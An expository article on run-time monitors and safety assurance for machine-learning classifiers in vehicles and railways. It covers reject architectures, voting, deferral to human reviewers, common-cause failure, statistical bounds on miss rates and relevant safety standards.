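The right response depends on the application. Railway components exchange messages in regular cycles, and if a component sends nothing for many cycles in a row, the system treats it as faulty and moves to a safe state. A car can ignore a few rejected images of a distant traffic sign if it recognises the sign early enough to brake. It can also use another source, such as its satellite position, or alert the driver. If a pedestrian detector rejects its output, the car will probably brake hard. An aircraft can't stop, so its systems have to carry on without the output. Sometimes a simpler function can take over, such as Salay and Czarnecki's rule that treats anything under eight feet tall as a pedestrian.

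Few systems can respond drastically to every alarm. The monitor in the earlier example rejected 650 of 10,000 images, which is about two a second for a camera that takes 30 images a second. A car that braked each time would be undriveable. It could instead wait for three rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, only about one image in 3,600 would start such a run. But successive images of the same scene are alike, so runs of rejections and runs of missed errors would both be more common than independence would imply.

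### Nine architectures

Khokhar and colleagues describe nine ways to build a fail-controlled classifier, most of them adapted from conventional fault-tolerant systems.

| Architecture | What raises the alarm | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Self-checking classifier | A measure built into the classifier, such as how close its score is to the boundary between two answers | Rejection |
| Watchdog timer | A run that finishes too early or too late | Rejection |
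| Input processor | Signs that the input is damaged, manipulated or unfamiliar | Rejection, often without running the classifier |
| Output processor | Low confidence or high entropy | Rejection |
| Safety wrapper | Checks before, during and after the run | Rejection |
| Recovery block | The monitor of the classifier now in use | The next classifier tries, and the block rejects if none is confident |
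| Voting | Fewer than *k* of *n* classifiers agree | Rejection |
| Weighted voting | Too little weight behind the leading answer | Rejection |
| Stacking | A further classifier that reads the answers and trust scores of the others | A final answer or a rejection |

An input processor can sometimes repair an image, for example by removing noise, and pass it to the classifier instead of rejecting it. A safety wrapper can read the activations if the engineers have access to them, and otherwise has to rely on inputs and outputs. A watchdog timer adds almost no overhead but detects few errors. Most image classifiers perform the same operations on every image, so an unusual running time points to a problem with the computer more often than to a wrong answer.

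In Melliar-Smith's classical recovery block, a single acceptance test checked the result of every module. Here each classifier has its own monitor, so if the first classifier is wrong with high confidence, the block accepts its answer and doesn't try the others. Khokhar and colleagues therefore recommend starting with classifiers that are seldom wrong when they answer, even if they reject many inputs, and ending with ones that seldom reject. If the last classifier never rejects an input, the block always gives an answer.

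In weighted voting, some classifiers' votes count more than others. The weights can be fixed in advance, for instance at 1 minus each classifier's rate of undetected errors, or they can depend on each classifier's confidence value for the current input.

### Rejections against correct answers

Khokhar and colleagues tested seven of the nine designs. They left out the watchdog timer because its results depend on the hardware, and the self-checking classifier because common software libraries don't provide the necessary measures. They used three tabular datasets and three image datasets, and added inputs of kinds that were not in the training data. These inputs made up 8% to 20% of each test set.

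The table gives the results for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The output check rejects answers with a confidence below 0.8. The input check is a second tree-based classifier. The wrapper rejects an answer if either check raises an alarm. Each cell gives the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted, followed by the share rejected.

| Data | No monitor | Output check | Input check | Wrapper |
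|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusions | 12.3%, 0% | 12.3%, 0.1% | 2.6%, 22.2% | 2.5%, 22.3% |
| Leaks on metro trains | 12.6%, 0% | 12.6%, 0.1% | 0.0%, 12.6% | 0.0%, 12.6% |
| Errors in software services | 6.2%, 0% | 5.6%, 2.9% | 1.8%, 6.6% | 1.4%, 9.2% |

The output check was almost useless here because the random forest nearly always had a confidence above 0.8. A single decision tree always had a confidence of 1, so no threshold could have worked. With logistic regression, a simpler classifier, the same threshold reduced the errors on network intrusions from 24.5% to 1.7% but rejected 62% of all outputs.

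The input check did much better. On the metro and software data, the published rates imply that nearly every input it rejected was of a new kind. These results may not carry over to operation, though. Khokhar and colleagues don't explain how they trained the check, and classifiers of this type learn from labelled examples, so its training data may have included the "unknown" inputs.

With images, the trade-off was less favourable. DenseNet, a convolutional network, gave a wrong answer on 18.1% of images with an input check, which rejected only 3.2% of outputs. With an output check, wrong answers fell to 5.1% but rejections rose to 32.7%, and at least half of the rejected answers were correct. (A separate table has the input check rejecting over 80% of the altered images. These made up a fifth of the test sets, so that cannot be right if it rejected 3.2% of outputs overall.)

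Voting let through the fewest errors of the combined designs. Recovery blocks let through more errors but kept more of the correct answers. On the tabular data, a recovery block whose last member never rejected anything accepted every input of an unknown kind, while plain voting rejected 82% to 100% of them.

Stacking was the only design that gave more correct answers than the classifier alone. On the metro data, it was almost always right. The final classifier had learned that when the other classifiers reject an input, something is probably wrong with the train. This rule suited the test because every unknown input in the tabular data was an attack, an error or a leak. In operation, unfamiliar inputs can also come from healthy equipment used in a new way, and the rule would classify those as faults. The rule also requires a yes/no task, because if the possible answers are pedestrian, cyclist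 and lamp post, a rejection doesn't indicate which is right.

### SPROUT: many signals and a learned decision

SPROUT is a safety wrapper that works without access to a classifier's internals. It needs the inputs, the answers and the proportions that the classifier gives to each possible answer. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*. It draws on nine measures of uncertainty, which use four sources of information:

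- **The output.** Two measures use softmax confidence and entropy.
- **The input.** One counts how many values lie outside their usual range. Another uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and rebuild it, and measures how badly it rebuilds the new input.
- **Other classifiers.** Four measures use further classifiers trained for the same task, mostly to see whether they agree with the answer.
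- **Similar cases.** One finds the most similar training examples and counts how many of them the classifier puts in the same class.

In SPROUT, a final classifier called the adjudicator receives these uncertainty measures and decides whether to reject the answer. Learned monitors such as ConfidNet have few errors to learn from, but engineers can train the adjudicator on errors from other tasks because it reads only uncertainty measures. For tabular data, Khokhar and colleagues trained it on more than 13 million classified cases from 26 datasets and tested it on the five left out, repeating this with five different splits. Engineers must still fit most of the uncertainty measures to training data from the new task.

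The results vary widely across the 35 datasets (31 tabular and four of images). On one set of network intrusions, logistic regression was wrong 22.63% of the time. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of the answers and left no errors, so almost every rejection was justified. On photographs of food, SPROUT reduced the errors of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, from 16.7% to 3.3%. It caught almost all errors on CIFAR-10 with few rejections, but only a small share of the errors on photographs of flowers and faces. It was also less effective with classifiers trained without labels, though it at least halved their errors. Adding SPROUT made classification four to five times slower.

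SPROUT is largely a form of voting with a learned rule for counting the votes, because most of the useful information came from the other classifiers. In the adjudicator's published importance scores, which sum to 1, comparisons with those classifiers score about 0.87 on labelled tabular data and 0.59 on images. Confidence and entropy together score 0.06 on the tabular data and 0.33 on images.

The choice of baseline therefore matters. Khokhar and colleagues compare each classifier with and without a monitor. They do not compare SPROUT with a plain confidence threshold that rejects as many answers, or with a majority vote of the classifiers it consults. In the intrusion example, those classifiers included boosted decision trees, which usually do better on tabular data than logistic regression. If the trees were nearly always right, using them instead would have removed the errors without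 rejecting a fifth of the answers.

### Voting and thresholds on handwritten digits

A smaller experiment shows the benefits and drawbacks of voting more directly. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) uses two fully connected and three convolutional networks that store each weight and activation in one or two bits. A network shown the same image 10,000 times always gave the same output. Two identical copies would therefore disagree only after a hardware fault, so Doran and Reif paired different networks. A pair's answer counts only if both networks agree, and otherwise the image is undecided. The table gives the results on 10,000 MNIST digits.

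| Networks | Misclassified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| One fully connected | 1.51–1.60% | – |
| One convolutional | 0.39–0.49% | – |
| Two fully connected | 1.12% | 0.73% |
| Two convolutional | 0.21–0.25% | 0.30–0.46% |
| One of each | 0.17–0.25% | 1.44–1.58% |

The convolutional network with one-bit weights and activations made 42 errors. Pairing it with the two-bit version left 24 errors and rejected 30 images, 12 of which it had classified correctly. Pairing it with the better of the fully connected networks, which was less similar to it than the two-bit version, left 17 errors but rejected 152 images, 127 of which it had classified correctly.

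Those 17 errors are also far more than chance would produce. If the two networks failed independently, they would both be wrong on fewer than one image in the whole test, and they would not always give the same wrong digit.

Doran and Reif also tried a threshold on the margin between a network's two highest scores. It reduced errors only slightly and left more images undecided. It also had to be set separately for each convolutional network, which is unsurprising because raw scores have no common scale. Doran and Reif do not compare the threshold with voting at the same number of rejections, so the experiment doesn't establish which is better. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that softmax confidence worked well on the same digits, though in an ordinary network with more precise numbers.

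Networks can also be combined without rejecting any inputs. When Doran and Reif added the scores of two convolutional networks and took the digit with the highest total, the pairs made between 34 and 37 errors, fewer than any single network but more than the pairs that could reject.

Changing the image may also help. One network misread eleven images of an 8 but recognised each of them at some angle when it was rotated. But the experimenters knew that the images showed 8s, and a system in operation would not have that information to choose the right angle.

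### When a second model answers

A system that must always give an answer can pass rejected inputs to a second model. In the running example, the monitor rejected 650 images, including 160 of the first network's 200 errors, and missed the other 40.

If the second model is wrong on 2% of the rejected images, it adds 13 errors, for a total of 53, compared with 200 without the monitor. But 2% may be its error rate on ordinary images, and the monitor has selected images that were difficult for the first network. If they are also difficult for the second model and it is wrong on 30% of them, it adds 195 errors. The total is then 235, which is worse than having no monitor.

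The first network misclassifies 160 of the 650 rejected images, or about 25%. The second model helps only if its error rate on those images is lower, and its accuracy on the full test set is weak evidence of that.

Khokhar and colleagues' image experiments suggest how much the difficult cases overlap between networks. With an output check, DenseNet rejected 32.7% of images and InceptionV3, another convolutional network, rejected 27.9%. Both networks rejected 23% of images, compared with the 9% or so expected if their rejections were unrelated. InceptionV3 therefore rejected about 70% of the images DenseNet rejected. If the same held in the example, a recovery block would leave about 455 of the 650 images unanswered. The undetected errors also overlapped. DenseNet made them on 5.1% of images, InceptionV3 on 6.5%, and both on about 4%.

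Doran and Reif's digit images give a more extreme case. The better fully connected network misclassified 1.5% of all images, but 88% (134 of 152) of those on which it disagreed with the one-bit convolutional network. Selecting inputs by disagreement picks out the weaker network's errors by design, so the error rate on low-confidence inputs would probably be lower than 88%, but it would be a mistake to assume it is only 1.5%.

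Before relying on the second model, engineers can measure its error rate on labelled inputs that the first monitor has rejected. A sample of 650 would give a usable estimate. If the error rate is too high, a model trained on different data or using a different sensor may do better, because it is less likely to fail on the same inputs.

### Deferring to people

A person can also answer the rejected inputs. Someone who reviewed the 650 images would have to get fewer than 160 wrong to improve on the network alone, and would spend three quarters of their time on images the network had already answered correctly.

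In *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024) propose a rule for choosing which predictions a person should review. Its threshold is the distance from a class average to the nearest known error, which is also the strictest threshold in their later work on softmax outputs. The threshold is about 0.7 for handwritten digits, and they expect every prediction below it to be correct. On test images, four of 9,838 correct predictions (0.04%) exceeded it, so the rule would rarely send a correct prediction to a reviewer.

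However, the published distances must have been measured from the average of the true class, which is unknown in operation. They average more than 1 for wrong predictions of most digits, but with ten classes an output can lie at most about 0.95 from the average of the class it predicts, because that class has the highest probability. If a monitor measures from the predicted class instead, a threshold of 0.7 defers only outputs with a confidence of about 0.5 or less. Wrong answers on these digits tended to have far higher confidence in Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment, so a reviewer would see few of them.

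A stricter threshold would catch more errors but give people more images to classify, and the increase would vary by digit. At a tenth of the original threshold, Sikar and colleagues expect to defer about 16% of images of the digit 8 but less than 3% of zeros and ones. They suggest that experts in each field set the threshold by weighing people's time against the risk. They did not test how accurately people classify the deferred images.

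An average alarm rate also understates the number of people needed, because alarms tend to cluster. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 driverless cars, each car asks for help once every ten hours, and each request takes two minutes to answer. That is 100 requests an hour, enough to keep three or four people busy. If something confuses cars across the whole city and each one asks for help every half hour, there are 2,000 requests an hour, which would occupy 67 people. A team of ten could answer 300 of them, so the queue would grow by 1,700 an hour.

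In December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, and requests for confirmation rose so sharply that a backlog formed. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. These requests may not have come from a confidence value, but a monitor that defers to people would create the same kind of load.

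Stopping to wait for an answer also caused problems. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some stopped taxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to move particular cars first. Remote assistance that treats each car separately is poorly suited to this. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

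Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), it then announced a software update to let the cars cross such junctions "more decisively". If the cars then send fewer requests for help, the queue of requests will be shorter in the next power cut, but the cars will also make more of the doubtful decisions without human review.

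## What can be claimed about dependability

A confidence value applies to one output, whereas a claim that a car or a train is dependable covers everything it will meet in years of use. Arguing from one to the other takes several steps, and each step needs its own evidence. The conclusion can only be about probabilities. Shaw (2026) argues in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that because generative AI is statistical, any assurance about its results is limited to probabilistic claims. The same applies to classifiers that learn from samples.

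### From an unusual value to an acceptable failure rate

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The value is abnormal. The evidence is a record of values from known inputs, a threshold, and a test that the monitor computes the value correctly.
2. Abnormal values go with errors. To show this, engineers need labelled outputs from the same version of the network, including plenty of wrong ones.
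3. The association holds in operation. The labelled inputs must resemble those that the system will meet, and somebody must notice if that changes.
4. The system responds in time. Only tests of the whole system can show this, because the response depends on brakes, timing and fallbacks as well as on the monitor.
5. The rate of harmful failures is therefore acceptably low. Somebody has to decide what rate is acceptable, and then combine the network's errors, the monitor's misses, the failed responses and the harm that false alarms cause.

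Most research on monitors concerns the link between abnormal values and errors, but it is easy to show that many alarms are real errors without showing how many errors raise an alarm. A safety argument relies mainly on the absence of an alarm, so it depends on the detection rate, which is the share of errors that the monitor catches. The digit monitor of Cheng and colleagues could prove that an activation pattern was new, but it missed almost a third of the errors.

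The response to an error signal gets less attention, although it can fail in ordinary ways. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) describe tests on a self-driving golf cart in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS), a set of technical notes from a British and Japanese project. A camera and a neural network recognised objects, and a laser ranging unit served as a safety monitor that could override them. In the laboratory, the network often classified a panel printed with the back of a car as a bed. The laser unit sometimes failed to detect an obstacle in the camera's blind spot, and judging by its log, the cart should have braked much earlier than it did. A single braking instruction brought the cart to a complete halt, so one false alarm was enough to stop it. Simulation had not revealed the poor recognition, the blind spot or the forced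 halt.

Suppose the monitor in the running example flags 160 of 200 wrong outputs, and the system responds in time to 95% of those alarms. It then handles 152 errors and 48 get through, compared with 40 if it responded to every alarm in time. The 490 false alarms may also cause harm. The hazard analysis in the TIGARS notes lists unnecessary stops as a hazard, because stopping in the middle of a junction is dangerous.

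Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the conclusion as an inequality:

Σ *P*(*i*) over inputs that satisfy *A* and *G* / Σ *P*(*i*) over inputs that satisfy *A* ≥ *AC*

*P*(*i*) is the probability of meeting input *i* in operation. *A* stands for the assumed operating conditions, *G* for the guarantees the system must meet, and *AC* for the lowest acceptable probability of meeting them. The guarantees can allow some wrong answers. For a pedestrian detector, they might limit the number of consecutive images in which the detector misses the same person.

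Nobody knows *P*(*i*) for road traffic, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. Burton calls the inference from the evidence to the inequality a "leap of faith", which engineers should make as small as they can.

### Common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes two or more components fail together. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of the 2003 North American blackout, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones because they were too similar.

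The main objection to monitors that read the network they check is that the monitor and the network often fail on the same inputs, because both depend on the same training data and learned features. If the training images contained no wheelchair users, for example, the network might mistake one for a shopping trolley, with activations and confidence normal for a trolley. A monitor with its own weights, such as ConfidNet, would not necessarily help, because it reads the same activations and learned from the same images.

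Multiplying the failure probabilities of a network and its monitor is a sound way to estimate the rate of undetected errors only if the two fail independently. Suppose the monitor is a second network that raises an alarm when its answer differs, and each network is wrong on 2% of images. The product is 0.04%, or 4 images in 10,000.

But suppose that 500 of the 10,000 images are difficult, and that each network is wrong on 30% of those and on about 0.5% of the others. Each network still makes about 200 errors. Both networks are wrong on 9% of the difficult images, or 45 images. If they give the same wrong answer on all 45, the monitor misses 45 of the roughly 200 errors.

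No hidden connection between the networks is needed for this. On any particular image, one network's mistake does not make the other's more likely, and the excess comes entirely from some images being harder than others. If *q* is the probability of error on a particular image, and it is the same for both networks, then

*P*(both wrong) = (average of *q*)² + (variance of *q*)

In the example, this is 0.0004 + 0.0041. The simple product is right only if the variance is zero, that is, if every image is equally difficult.

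Experiments with conventional software support the same conclusion. Bloomfield and colleagues cite one on missile-detection programs and another on a programming competition with thousands of entrants. On average, adding a second, differently written program reduced the probability of failure by one or two orders of magnitude. That is a large benefit, but if programs that each fail once in 10,000 runs failed independently, the reduction would be four orders. One explanation is that separate teams make similar mistakes because the same parts of the problem are hard. Doran and Reif's digit networks also failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

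The assumption matters most when engineers multiply several times. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, consider a driverless freight train with three detection modules. Each module has two channels, one using a neural network and one using conventional image processing, and both are assumed to miss 4% of obstacles. The calculation then goes as follows:

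- Both channels of a module miss the obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
- All three modules miss it with probability 0.0016³, or about 4 in a billion.
- With two obstacles or degraded images a day, the rate of dangerous misses is about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour, far below the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷.

If one obstacle in 1,000 is of a kind that all six channels miss, such as a pale object lying in snow, the rate of dangerous misses is at least 8 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, over 800 times the tolerable rate. The rate is tolerable only if no more than about one obstacle in 830,000 is missed by all six channels.

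Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test of independence that identifies the pixels on which each channel based its answer and checks whether the two sets are statistically related. They report no result, and the test seems poorly suited to the purpose. Two channels that correctly recognise the same obstacle ought to rely on the same pixels. Even if the test finds no relation, it can't rule out a shared failure as rare as one in 830,000. Ruling out such a failure directly would require about 2.5 million obstacle images without a joint miss.

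### How many errors a test needs

A monitor that shares the network's weaknesses can still be useful, provided that engineers measure its detection rate on the network's actual errors. The following equation holds however closely the two depend on each other:

*P*(wrong and missed) = *P*(wrong) × *P*(missed, given that the output is wrong)

In the running example, this is 2% × 20% = 0.4%. Melliar-Smith's *f* × *g* is also exact if *g* comes from errors that the module really makes. But without independence, engineers can't take *g* from other sources, such as injected bit flips, another network's errors or the monitor's accuracy on inputs in general.

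Collecting enough real errors is laborious. Suppose that the monitor catches all *n* errors in a test. If its true miss rate were *m*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* ≈ 3/*n*

If a monitor catches all n errors in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/n, where the 3 comes from −ln 0.05 (2.996). With 30 errors, all caught, the miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. Bounding it below 1% takes about 300 errors if all are caught, and more if any are missed.

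| Errors missed in the test | Errors needed for a 1% bound | Labelled inputs, network wrong on 2% | Labelled inputs, network wrong on 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 14,950 | 149,500 |
| 1 | 473 | 23,650 | 236,500 |
| 2 | 628 | 31,400 | 314,000 |

These figures assume independent inputs. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 15,000 in just over eight minutes, but they might show only a few dozen different scenes. The labels must also be accurate. If 1% are wrong, about 150 correct outputs will be counted as errors, alongside 300 real ones.

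For many monitors, no amount of labelling would support a 1% bound, because they miss too many errors. In Weiss and Tonella's tests, for example, softmax confidence missed almost half of the errors on CIFAR-10.

The safety argument needs the rate of undetected errors, which engineers can bound directly. If 15,000 inputs produce no undetected error, the upper bound on that rate is 3/15,000, or 0.02%, whether the network made 300 errors or 30. As the table suggests, a better network does make its monitor's miss rate harder to test. With 30 errors instead of 300, the bound on the miss rate is ten times looser, but the bound on undetected errors stays the same because the network is also wrong a tenth as often.

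Even 0.02% is far too high for a train or a car. At 30 images a second, it would allow up to 22 undetected errors an hour, some of which might cause harm. Establishing a rate below 10⁻⁷ an hour from failure-free operation alone would take 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years with one train. Bloomfield and colleagues quote an estimate that developers would have to drive autonomous cars hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety this way. Burton therefore expects that direct measurement will seldom be enough, and wants further evidence about each type of error and each measure against it.

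### When the measured rate stops applying

A miss rate is an average over the errors in the test, so it can change even if the network and the monitor stay the same. Suppose a monitor misses 0.5% of errors in daylight and 40% at night, and 99% of the errors in the test occurred in daylight. Its overall miss rate is 0.9%. If half the errors in winter occur at night, the miss rate for that season is about 20%. The network may also make more errors in the dark, which would further increase the number of undetected errors.

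The earlier figure is then no longer valid, and collecting more summer images would only make it more precise. Engineers can measure separate rates for day and night and recombine them if they know the new mix and nothing else has changed, but they cannot do this for conditions that nobody thought to test.

Retraining can have a similar effect. In the TIGARS project, a network classified computer-network sessions as harmless or malicious. Retraining it on twice as much data raised its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions from 97.7% to 99%, but it now misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously classified correctly. Bloomfield and colleagues call these regression faults and note that they make up less than 0.5% of the test cases. However, they account for nearly half of the retrained network's roughly 1,700 errors, and a monitor tested on the old network's errors would not have been tested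 on these.

A monitor can also have a low average miss rate but still miss many of the errors that matter most. Suppose that a monitor catches all 300 errors in a test, of which 297 are cars mistaken for vans and three are pedestrians mistaken for lamp posts. The upper bound on the overall miss rate is 1%, but the upper bound for the pedestrian errors alone is 63%, because the test included only three of them.

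If pedestrian errors remain 1% of all errors, engineers would need 30,000 errors, and hence 1.5 million images, to collect 300 pedestrian errors. They can collect them faster by seeking out difficult pictures of pedestrians, but the result then applies only to pedestrians like those in the pictures and cannot be used to estimate how often such errors occur on the road.

### What safety standards ask of error detection

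A car's learned classifier falls under at least two kinds of safety requirement. Functional safety standards such as ISO 26262 cover malfunctions, which Burton describes as random hardware faults or systematic mistakes in hardware and software. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but aren't good enough for the situation. This includes an intact network that misclassifies a cyclist as a pedestrian. Fault-injection results therefore support only the functional safety part of the argument, even when detection rates are high.

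According to Burton, ISO 21448 requires a quantitative acceptance criterion for each safety goal and validation targets that can support it. Burton also proposes a required diagnostic coverage, or detection rate, for each class of error. A high rate for one class would then not compensate for a low rate in another, which addresses the problem of the three pedestrians.

In an excerpt from an analysis of a pedestrian detector, Burton pairs types of error with checks. Data from another sensor can reveal a missed pedestrian, and plausibility checks can catch a false detection. The excerpt lists no run-time check for an ordinary misclassification. Burton treats unreliable confidence there as a defect to correct during design, through temperature scaling, but elsewhere lists estimates of prediction certainty among the possible run-time measures.

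*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) explains how engineers could comply with IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, by adding a monitor to a learned component. The 2010 edition requires them to establish that the two are sufficiently independent, which is hard to do with these monitors. They must analyse common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which one component's failure causes the other to fail, and remove the causes. The learned component then no longer counts as safety-related, and the monitor takes on the safety requirement that originally applied to the learned component.

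A laser unit with conventional software might satisfy this. A monitor that reads logits is unlikely to, because the network has to compute those logits and so remains part of the safety mechanism. Running the threshold comparison on a separate processor would protect it from some hardware faults, but the logits would still depend on what the network has learned.

Redundant networks face a similar obstacle on the railways. Gleirscher and colleagues note that the railway signalling standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. They therefore use UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which allows a safety argument to include the errors that remain after imperfect training. In 2022, Burton proposed that the machine-learning standards then being prepared, including ISO PAS 8800, should refer to a causal model of how such errors arise and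 lead to failures.

### Self-reports and independent checks

Many engineers regard a network's uncertainty as an estimate of its reliability that the surrounding safety system can use. Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, describe a car in which each stage of perception passes on its uncertainty along with its result. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a harmless object, a fallback can still prevent a collision when the confidence is low, but nothing prevents it when the confidence is high. They add that this design is possible only if the uncertainty values are reliable enough.

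A run-time monitor can be judged by the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted and the share that are correct and accepted. On CIFAR-10, one monitor could reduce the share of accepted errors from almost 12% to 2%, but only 75% of images then received a correct answer. The monitor rejected the other 23% of outputs, more than half of which were correct. In both shares, a harmless error counts as much as one that endangers a pedestrian.

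Assurance researchers, who study how to justify claims about safety, tend to want a check that can work when the network's own values are misleading. The TIGARS note on diversity recommends using different sensors, training data, network designs and development teams, so that no single learned component needs as much trust. It also calls trusted checkers essential to a high level of safety. But it warns against assuming that different components fail independently, and recommends measuring how often they fail together. In the golf cart's blind spot, for example, the camera could not see the obstacle and the laser unit sometimes missed it too.

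The same note describes a use for the network's own score in a chain of networks that detects malicious sessions. The first network answers if its score is close to 0 or 1. Otherwise, it passes the session to a second network, trained only on sessions that were difficult for the first, and so on. The note reports a significant improvement over a single network.

A middling score can be interpreted as a sign that the input is difficult. If that is right, the score also predicts where a second network is likely to fail, because failures coincide on inputs that are difficult for both networks. Training the second network on difficult cases may reduce this problem, but if the first network gave a wrong answer a high score, the process would still end before reaching the second.

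Both sides can accept that a confidence threshold reduces errors on inputs like those in the test, but they disagree about whether this is enough to relieve the network of its safety requirement. The assurance researchers have the stronger case, because a measured detection rate covers only the kinds of error that occurred in the measurement. A check based on a different physical principle gives some reason to expect protection against other kinds. Their advice is harder to follow when no such check exists, as Dario and colleagues report for complex vision tasks. Engineers then have to rely on the measured rate and restrict the system to the conditions in which they measured it.

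### Safety arguments updated at run time

Engineers usually complete a safety argument before a system enters service. Some recent proposals would instead update it during operation, partly to deal with changing conditions.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, update confidence in a detector during operation with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events with a table of conditional probabilities for each. Their example is a self-parking car. They start from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, trace the events that could lead to it, and make these events nodes in the network. Other nodes represent the training data, the tests and the detector's uncertainty, which they estimate with Monte Carlo dropout. In operation, the system enters the current rain, light and speed into the network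 and calculates a new confidence in the detector.

Suppose that, in heavy rain, the detector is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that the dropout runs agree closely in 90% of the cases where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. If they agree now, the probability that the detector is right is

0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.92

But if the runs agree in 80% of the wrong cases, the result is only 0.82, and the chance of error rises from 8% to 18%. That 80% is the monitor's miss rate in heavy rain, a single entry in the table. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use initial values set by experts and suggest refining them with operational or simulated data. Until someone measures the miss rate, the calculation makes an expert's guess look more precise than it is.

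When a hazard requires several events at once, the method multiplies their probabilities, which is valid only if the events are independent. It also measures the completeness of the training data as the fraction of samples that show relevant scenarios, so a dataset would score 100% even if every image showed the same rainy car park.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, separate doubt from lack of evidence. In subjective logic, an opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. With *r* observations in favour and *s* against, they are

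belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Their example is a network that detects traffic cones. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. (They then add some uncertainty by hand, because the test data may have flaws.)

In simulated driving, a monitor checks ten images at a time. An image counts against the claim if the network misses at least half of the nearby cones, and for it otherwise. The method adds these counts to the earlier evidence. If any image in the group counted against the claim, the method also moves some belief directly to disbelief, so confidence drops immediately after a violation and recovers slowly. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that this penalty departs from Bayesian updating, but they consider a prompt reaction more important.

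The resulting number is hard to interpret as confidence in a claim, because the test counts give the same belief, 0.956, whether the claim is that the network finds at least 90% of cones or at least 99%. Yet the counts strongly support the first claim and contradict the second, since a network that found 99% would have missed only about 24 of the 2,440 cones.

The run-time evidence has a similar weakness. An image counts in favour of the claim even if the network misses four cones out of ten, and under the published rules, so does an image with no cones. At 30 images a second, an hour on a motorway with no cones would supply 108,000 favourable observations and raise the belief above 0.99. The method also assumes that successive groups of images are independent, which Herd and Heinemann acknowledge as a limitation.

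The most serious obstacle to using the monitor on the road is that it counts missed cones by comparing the network's output with the simulator's record of where the cones are. A real car has no such record, so it would need another sensor, later labelling by people, or an indirect sign of error. UL 4600 provides for such signs as safety performance indicators, and Herd and Heinemann give the number of low-confidence classifications as an example. Confident errors would not raise that number, so they would count as evidence that the system is safe.

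They also suggest more modest uses, such as alerting a fleet operator when disbelief stays high, or deciding when to collect new data and retrain. These uses require only that the number tends to fall when performance gets worse. Engineers could test this by comparing the number with labelled samples from the fleet.
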